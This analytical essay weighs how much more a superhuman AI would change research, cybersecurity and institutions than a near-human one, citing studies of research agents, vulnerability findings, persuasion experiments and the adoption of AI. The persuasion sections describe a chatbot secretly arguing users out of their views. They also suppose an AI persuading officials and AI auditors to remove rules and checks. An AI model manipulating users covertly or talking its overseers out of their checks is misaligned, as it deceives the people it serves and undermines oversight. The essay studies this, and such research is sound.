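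AI agents did worse at open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model is given a different kind of data than before. Because the papers weren't public, the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

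They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired servers that kept crashing. Most of the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' judgement was poor, though. They started with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human researchers, but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

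The agents could also ask a copy of the model to review their drafts. Over fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything. But if AI does recognise bad research better than it produces good research, developers could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers, and the weakness might not last.

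*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) points to a similar weakness. Agents chose their own questions and produced five complete papers without human input on the research. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and scored them low on novelty.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly the same ways, which makes it less likely that one model or its supporting software was to blame. Both models are several months old, though, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human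 researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of AI progress comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving a number, such as a model's score after training. This is the biggest uncertainty, and Kirgis and colleagues raise it themselves. Agents are already very good at the second kind of work. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Mathematics also resembles the second kind of work, because an open problem comes with a precise question and a reliable way to check the answer.

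Poor judgement is a lack of ability rather than an institutional constraint, and a superhuman AI researcher would by definition not have this problem. The CRUX result therefore suggests that such a system would achieve much more than today's agents. If today's agents can do most of the steps but fail at the few that decide whether the rest was worthwhile, a system that could also do those few would be far more useful.

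### The last few tasks

How much more useful a more capable AI is depends on how tightly research tasks depend on one another. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the ceiling on research as L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is one half, the ceiling is L/(1 − α)². If AI can do half of the tasks, that is 4L, or four times what the researchers could achieve alone. At 90% it is 100L, and at 99% it is 10,000L.

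The square has two sources. When AI takes over half of the tasks, all the researchers can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The tasks AI does in unlimited quantity also stop holding back the total, which doubles it again.

Real computing power is limited. Let X be the amount of work that AI can supply on the available computers, measured in the same units as L. With σ at one half, total research is then

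R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L),

as long as α is below X/(L + X). Above that point, AI has more tasks to cover than it can do well, people go back to helping with some of them, and the total is simply L + X.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies 10 times as much work as people | AI supplies 100 times as much | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6L | 4.0L | 4L |
| 90% | 11L | 55L | 100L |
| 99% | 11L | 101L | 10,000L |

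More computers barely help when AI can do only half of the tasks. Automating the last tasks also makes little difference when computers are scarce, because going from 90% to 99% only spreads the same computers over more work. The gap between a system that covers 90% of research and one that covers 99% is therefore zero in the first column, less than twofold in the second and a hundredfold in the third. A superhuman system would also do each task better, which Tadepalli treats as equivalent to supplying more work, so it would move right in the table as well as down, for instance from 11L to 101L.

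These numbers are very sensitive to σ. The ceiling at 99% is only 100L if σ is zero, meaning that no task can make up for any other, but about 134,000L if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli considers most plausible. With σ at one half, Anthropic's 26% would imply a ceiling of 1.8L. This happens to agree with the company's view that its research is not yet twice as fast, though the work behind that 26% still needs human supervisors.

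Progress can keep accelerating without more computers or researchers only if each doubling of the total research done so far at least doubles both the work that AI gets out of each computer and the ceiling. Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of research raises the first about 2.1-fold and the second about 11-fold. The first estimate barely meets the requirement, and both are uncertain. In simulations that varied the inputs over the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of runs, though Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. A more robust finding is that the work AI gets out of each computer was the tighter limit in 80% of runs.

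The 11-fold figure depends on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The estimate is weakest in extending results from METR's tasks to research as a whole. Agents already do well at tasks with a clear pass mark, but the CRUX agents failed at work without one. If judgement improves more slowly than METR's measure, the ceiling will rise more slowly too.

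### Computing power and experiments

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. They also need computing power for experiments, because testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists five possible bottlenecks: human labour, data, and computing power to run the AI, to run experiments, and to train the next model.

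They express the strength of the loop as a sum. Let a be the percentage by which 1% better algorithms change the rate of further improvement directly. This is usually well below one, because the easiest ideas go first. Let b be the percentage by which 1% more capable AI raises that rate, and c the percentage by which 1% better algorithms raise capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1.

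With invented values of 0.4 for a, 1.5 for b and 0.3 for c, the sum a + bc is 0.85 and progress slows down. If b rises to 2.5, the sum is 1.15 and progress speeds up. A shortage of computers for experiments lowers b because more ideas wait longer to be tested, so the loop can weaken even while the AI improves.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual strength of the loop with an index that combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it has risen lately. This estimate is more pessimistic than Tadepalli's, but both are rough and close enough to the threshold that better data could move them to either side.

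Some growth in computing power comes from outside the loop. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides recent growth into three parts. Each year, computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, which multiply to about 11-fold growth a year. AI research acts most directly on the third part. If it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain in efficiency would rise from 3-fold to 9-fold, and the total to about 34-fold. If spending on hardware also stopped growing, the total would still be 13.5-fold, slightly more than today.

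That calculation treats the three parts as independent, but they probably are not. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on increases in computing power, which shortages of electricity or capital could slow. Companies that make chips and power stations also face all the bottlenecks that programmers at AI companies avoid.

Slow adoption elsewhere could still limit the laboratories' funding. Customers pay for much of the computing power, so if hospitals and offices take decades to find a use for better AI, revenue may grow too slowly to pay for the next data centre. This constraint is weak as long as investors are willing to pay in advance. It would also slow all AI development without making superhuman systems any more like near-human ones.

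The capability gap can therefore widen quickly inside a few firms even while bottlenecks slow the wider economy. While most organisations are still learning to use near-human AI, companies with enough computing power could be building and using far more capable systems. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves rapidly only at the narrow skills that AI research needs, with little effect on output elsewhere. The gap would then not appear in national productivity figures.

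## Software flaws: attackers move before defenders can patch

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not want to sell to the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

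The slow steps in medicine delay anyone who wants to bring a treatment to patients. In computer security, slow steps mostly delay defenders. If better AI speeds up attackers and barely helps defenders, slow institutions will widen the risk gap between near-human and superhuman AI rather than closing it.

### From a flaw to a repaired computer

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is a way of using that mistake. Open-source software is software that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes how the maintainers of such software learn of flaws.

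The AI first flags a flaw, which may be a false alarm. In a step called triage, Anthropic or an outside security firm tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainers then decide whether they agree with the report, write a patch and test that it doesn't break anything else. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Finally, every user has to install the new version, and a hospital may first want to check that it works with its other systems. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update.

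Every step needs people who have other work to do, and nobody can order volunteers to hurry. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

An attacker can find a flaw and develop an exploit without convincing a maintainer that the flaw is serious, and an exploit that fails on half of its targets may still be good enough. Attackers can also locate a flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version, so releasing a patch increases the danger for people who have not yet installed it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches, and that Google's researchers think this may be easier for them than discovering unknown flaws.

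### How large a step was Mythos?

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had called the two models equal, but some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of their tests were too easy to separate the models.

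The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that earlier AI tools had missed in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

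Two comparisons between weaker and stronger models suggest a larger difference. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have spent more effort the second time, though it also had fewer easy flaws left to find. Mythos Preview completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had completed it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise found the most significant improvement in attacks with many steps. Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit, wrote that the institute could not determine whether the model was a threat to well-defended systems.

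Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but developing exploits helps attackers more directly. It helps defenders mainly by proving that a flaw is real.

### What happened to 37,966 findings

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
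| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that proved real | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The stages overlap because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review. Even so, the table shows that defenders got much less benefit than the number of candidates would suggest. A model that produced only a fifth as many candidates would still have given the outside firms more than they managed to review.

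VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, was much harsher about these results. Its analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. According to Poireault's article on the analysis, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers.

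The count of 217 comes from a status label in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's total of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. By Anthropic's total, progress since September was faster than VulnCheck suggests. VulnCheck's earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gave Anthropic's total as 421, so maintainers had patched about 200 more flaws in roughly two months. Even at that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than three years to clear.

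Many of those reports will never need a patch. The maintainers of curl examined 25 reports from Anthropic, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, and judged the other six to be minor. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Somebody still has to read each report to find out whether it is a false alarm.

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, compared with about 100 a month before June (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Oracle fixed 1,449 in July, up from 309 a year earlier (Olivier, 2026, *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*). Anthropic's ledger leaves out repairs that Glasswing partners make to their own products, so the table understates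 what the programme achieved. As with electric motors, organisations have had very different results with the same tool.

But Microsoft's customers now have about fourteen times as many patches to install, and installing them quickly carries its own risk. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. The update changed how the company's software detected attacks and did not repair a flaw, but organisations face the same dilemma with an urgent patch. They can test it first and stay open to attack for longer, or install it immediately and risk breaking their own systems.

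AI had not solved this problem by mid-2026. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely blocked every route of attack without also changing what the program did. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. These were difficult cases, and a superhuman programmer would presumably write better patches, but it could not install them without the computer owner's agreement.

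### How slow patching can widen the gap

As an invented example, suppose near-human AI lets attackers build an exploit 40 days after a flaw becomes known, and superhuman AI cuts this to 2 days. If AI could write, test and install patches without waiting for people, defenders would need 30 days with near-human AI and 1 day with superhuman AI. Because they do have to wait for people, they need 60 days with near-human AI and 50 days with superhuman AI.

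| | Exploit ready after | Patch installed after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-human AI, no waiting | 40 days | 30 days | 0 |
| Superhuman AI, no waiting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Near-human AI, with waiting | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Superhuman AI, with waiting | 2 | 50 | 48 |

Superhuman AI leaves users exposed for more than twice as long as near-human AI does, even though it makes patching faster. Defenders have to wait, which reduces their gain to 10 days, while attackers still gain 38. Without the waiting, users would be equally safe at both levels of AI.

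The result changes if near-human AI already lets attackers build an exploit in 3 days. Users are then exposed for 57 days with near-human AI and 48 with superhuman AI, so the stronger system makes them slightly safer. In that case, superhuman AI would add risk mainly by helping attackers build exploits that near-human AI could not, or by helping one attacker use many exploits at once.

Attackers take months to exploit some software flaws and less than a day to exploit others. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of this fall may reflect a rise in the number of new flaws, which makes it likely that more of the exploited flaws are new. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck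 set up decoy copies of a health-record system in November and that attackers began to exploit five flaws within 24 hours of their official registration. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now gives federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws.

### A constant share of a growing total

If AI had given attackers a decisive advantage, successful attacks should have risen sharply in 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 known flaws that year by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

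Even if attackers exploit a constant 1.4% of new vulnerabilities, the number they exploit grows with the total. By one count, there were 48,150 new vulnerabilities in 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 up to 14 November. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 674 flaws in 2025 and 1,367 in 2026 up to that date, which is close to the 1,363 that VulnCheck listed. The share would have had to fall to 0.7% for the number of exploited flaws to stay the same.

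Other counts show smaller increases. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that published vulnerabilities rose by 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list of exploited ones rose by 37%, so the exploited share fell by about a third. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts Google's figure for the growth in exploitation at almost 100%. The true increase is therefore uncertain, but all of these counts rose.

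Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of such figures, advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the total number of registered vulnerabilities. The total has grown partly because more organisations can now register vulnerabilities, and catalogues record when they listed an exploited flaw rather than when the attacks began. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the damage, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands of hospitals.

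Some evidence suggests that defenders are getting to the flaws first. By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 registered vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that in July VulnCheck had put the share for all AI-discovered flaws at about 1%. But many of these flaws are recent, so attackers have had little time to use them. Attackers may also already have more flaws than they can use, because they still need to choose victims, turn access into money and avoid arrest. If so, better AI will help them little until it also helps with those steps.

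Attackers' advantage may also fade over time. Talos expects the surge in new vulnerabilities to level off once AI has worked through old code, and Anthropic expects developers to catch most flaws before they release a program. Defenders could then make software safer with a superhuman system than with a near-human one. In that case, the wider risk gap would last only until existing software is fixed, though computers that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

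### Restriction or resilience

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks dangers like these may call for unusual government powers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he praises *AI as Normal Technology* and accepts that its predictions about the economy have held up so far. Growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and even radiologists' jobs and wages are rising. But he worries that AI, unlike cars or power stations, could improve itself. In Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he also argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Thompson does not specify those rules.

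Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separating two arguments that readers of their earlier work often merge. Their prediction of slow effects on jobs and the economy depends on slow diffusion. Their view of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The best-known proponents of slow diffusion therefore do not use it to argue that stronger AI adds little risk of misuse.

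They rely instead on resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms first spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people who reported flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and improved automated testing and patching. Governments did not restrict access to computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches for flaws automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program many unusual inputs to see which make it fail, and a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would lead to each part of the code. Kapoor and Narayanan call such tools superhuman because they have long found flaws on a scale that people cannot match. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders funded much of their development and had better access to the systems being tested.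 Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should require extraordinary measures if society has already absorbed superhuman flaw-finding.

The precedent is good evidence about finding flaws but weaker evidence about exploiting them, where Epoch AI saw the clearest jump. A fuzzer can show that an input crashes a program, but turning the crash into control of the computer usually still takes considerable skill. An AI that supplies this skill removes an obstacle that fuzzers left in place. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful and that, for a time, fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites. They do not expect this transition to go smoothly by default.

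Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restriction rests more on the burdens it would impose and how hard it would be to sustain. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not the attackers, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, but they were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would soon have to control models anyone can download, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A cheaper training method could make the whole effort fail at once.

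They do accept limited delays. Testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they think restricted access may help in the short run. Glasswing gives some idea of how much a delay helps. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and roughly the same amount of time passed between the programme's launch and Anthropic's count of 629 patches. Large companies repaired thousands of flaws in those months, while volunteers and the users of their software benefited much less.

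This unevenness is also a problem for the resilience argument. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as the places most in need of better defences, but according to their own theory of diffusion, these organisations will take longest to adopt new tools. They acknowledge that resilience needs many bodies to act together and that the US government has been bad at this, but they still prefer it because defences spread across society do not all fail together.

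Some of the historical examples avoid the problem of slow patching. A company that makes its browser or operating system safer protects millions of people, particularly if the software updates itself. But a hospital has to attend to its own old scanner, which may stop working after an update. Resilience is therefore most plausible where a few capable firms can fix flaws for everyone else, and least plausible where each user has to act before an attacker does.

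## Persuasion and competition: can AI remove the bottlenecks?

Most of the bottlenecks so far have stayed in place however good the AI was. A capable enough system might remove some of them. If superhuman AI could do this and near-human AI could not, slow institutions would hold back only the weaker system, and both the impact gap and the risk gap would widen.

There are three main proposals for how AI could remove the bottlenecks. It could persuade officials and voters to change the rules. It could do the work of adoption itself, joining a firm much as a new employee does. Or competition could push people to drop their own checks while the rules stay the same.

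### A prediction about persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that humans are already close to the limit in persuasion because most of the remaining error is unavoidable, whereas chess left machines a lot of room to improve on human play.

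The AI Futures Project replied that there is no reason to put the limit on persuasiveness at the human level. It argued that someone who had known only one village could not have predicted how charismatic Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs would be. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's guess about where the limit lies, but it doesn't show that anything can be much more persuasive than the best human.

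Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 6,923 people online to be persuaded. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

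The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with an AI chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
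| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

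The AI lost its advantage when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted AI wrote about 55 words per message, tied with the coached debaters, and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

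The AI therefore won by volume. That advantage may be smaller with officials, because a lobbying firm with a month to write a brief is not limited to 54 words at a time. A near-human system that argues no better than a good debater already has the advantage of speed. The experiments don't show how much a superhuman system's better arguments would add, because they compared AI with people rather than weaker AI with much stronger AI.

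In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For persuasion, the evidence contradicts their reason for the prediction, since trained people were clearly not near the limit in text conversations. The prediction itself is harder to settle because it is about persuading people to act against their own interest, and changing an opinion about a policy doesn't require that. Giving away money comes closer, but nobody could lose more than £1, and many donors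 presumably thought it well spent. The canvassers also worked alone, without AI tools. A fair test would compare AI with a team of professionals and involve a larger sacrifice that people later regretted.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Even a persuasive AI needs people to talk to. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in three American states to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which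 a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero and only about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

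Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the message, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw it. But people who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than people who had fewer. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably a weak form of persuasion. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

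This experiment barely tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it had no human persuaders and measured opinions, not actions. It is more relevant to compression. A model twice as persuasive in every conversation would have moved the three-question index about twice as far, which is still only a fifth of what one open conversation achieved. A more capable model might create better opportunities to persuade, but pushing harder makes the attempt easier to detect. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and did not train it for persuasion, so a determined company could probably do somewhat better.

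An AI would have more opportunities to persuade officials than the general public. Most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, but someone who uses one to draft regulations discusses policy with it all day. An AI trying to change a rule would need to reach only a few such people, and they would be asking for its advice. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets.

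### From an opinion to a law

Persuading an official can change a law or procedure only if the effect lasts until the official acts, and in these experiments most of it faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. Repeated conversations might keep an opinion in place, but nobody has tested this.

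Reforms usually need several people to agree. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Suppose a reform needs the consent of three opponents, and each decides independently. The AI would win over all three about 11% of the time, and the best human group about 4%. The AI's advantage therefore grows from 1.4-fold with one person to 2.8-fold with three. If the people involved can be persuaded, needing more of them to agree increases the better persuader's relative advantage, although even the better persuader would fail most of the time.

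But persuasion can't remove a step that nobody involved has the power to waive. A health minister who wants faster drug approvals may need a new statute, and the regulator would still need data from patients. Officials also hear from opponents, who can use the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence may then pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

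Superhuman persuasion could thus remove some political obstacles that near-human persuasion would not, mainly where a few people have wide discretion. The experiments make this more plausible than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but they are far from showing that AI could persuade a legislature to rewrite its rules.

### AI that does the work of adoption

AI might not need to persuade anyone to change a procedure if it can fit into the existing one. The AI Futures Project argues that people can use a general, fairly humanlike system much as a lawyer uses a paralegal or a politician uses a staffer, without first redesigning the office. It cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

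A paralegal, though, also learns which clients need careful handling and which of the firm's written rules nobody follows. Today's AI is often poor at this, as Google researchers found when they put an AI colleague into teams. If superhuman AI could learn such things quickly, firms would adopt it faster, and it would also do the work better.

Suppose a firm needs 24 months to adopt an AI system. Connecting software, writing down procedures and training staff take 18 months, and getting departments to agree on who does what takes another 6. If people do all of this work, adoption takes 24 months however capable the system is. If near-human AI halves the first 18 months and superhuman AI finishes that work almost at once, adoption takes 15 months with near-human AI and about 6 with superhuman AI. Almost all of the remaining delay for the superhuman system is the time departments take to agree,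 but the firm still adopts it about nine months sooner.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) describe a related effect inside organisations. They start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. They argue that powerful AI weakens this obstacle by writing down previously tacit knowledge and processing much more of it. Head offices could then direct work that they now have to leave to local staff. The argument is theoretical, but it implies that better AI would loosen one of the main bottlenecks in firms.

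### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace. Its 2025 examples from government and the military include a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. *AI 2027* had expected such contracts in late 2026. The project also mentions reports that officials had used a chatbot to set tariffs. The reports were based on the published rates, which matched a formula that four popular models recommended. The government denied the reports.

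These examples are evidence of willingness to use AI more than of results. A contract shows only that something was bought, and frequent use could mean tidying up emails. Later developments reveal more about what officials want from AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi report that the Pentagon's research chief wants employees to have AI agents check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. AI would then be part of the approval process as well as the work that needs approval.

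Farrell and Shalizi also describe DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. Its staff used language models and agents for many open-ended tasks, often very badly. Shortly after the 2024 election, either Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to the project whether dismissing many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. This is one anonymous remark, and Farrell and Shalizi stress that the cuts had many causes. Still, it suggests that people may remove an institution because they expect a capable AI, before they have one.

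An aggressive adopter can therefore hasten the harm from AI without hastening the benefit. Armed forces have another reason to hurry, since a commander who waits for a careful review may lose to one who doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption comes from hospitals, courts and insurers, so it gives little reason to expect the same caution in an army.

### When checking costs more than the work

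A check is a fixed bottleneck only if people cannot skip it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it takes human time. AI can then do more and more work that people cannot afford to check. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will often use this work unchecked, instead of holding it in the queue that Amdahl's law would predict, because the firm keeps the gains and other people bear much of the risk.

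They point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produce results a person can judge in seconds. If so, we can't infer from the rapid spread of those uses how firms will treat work that takes days to check.

An invented example shows how this could affect the risk gap. A firm earns $1,000 from each job its AI does. A serious fault costs the firm $10,000 and other people $40,000. A human check catches every fault. Superhuman AI makes fewer mistakes, but its work is harder to follow, which makes it more expensive to check.

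| Per job | Near-human AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | 5% | 2% |
| Cost of checking | $200 | $600 |
| Firm's gain if it checks | $800 | $400 |
| Firm's expected gain if it doesn't | $500 | $800 |
| What the firm does | Checks | Doesn't check |
| Expected loss to other people | $0 | $800 |

The better system does more harm because it is so reliable and so hard to check that the firm stops checking it. If the firm had to pay the whole cost of a fault, it would expect to gain nothing from unchecked superhuman work and would go back to checking. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms bear such losses, along with public investment in verification.

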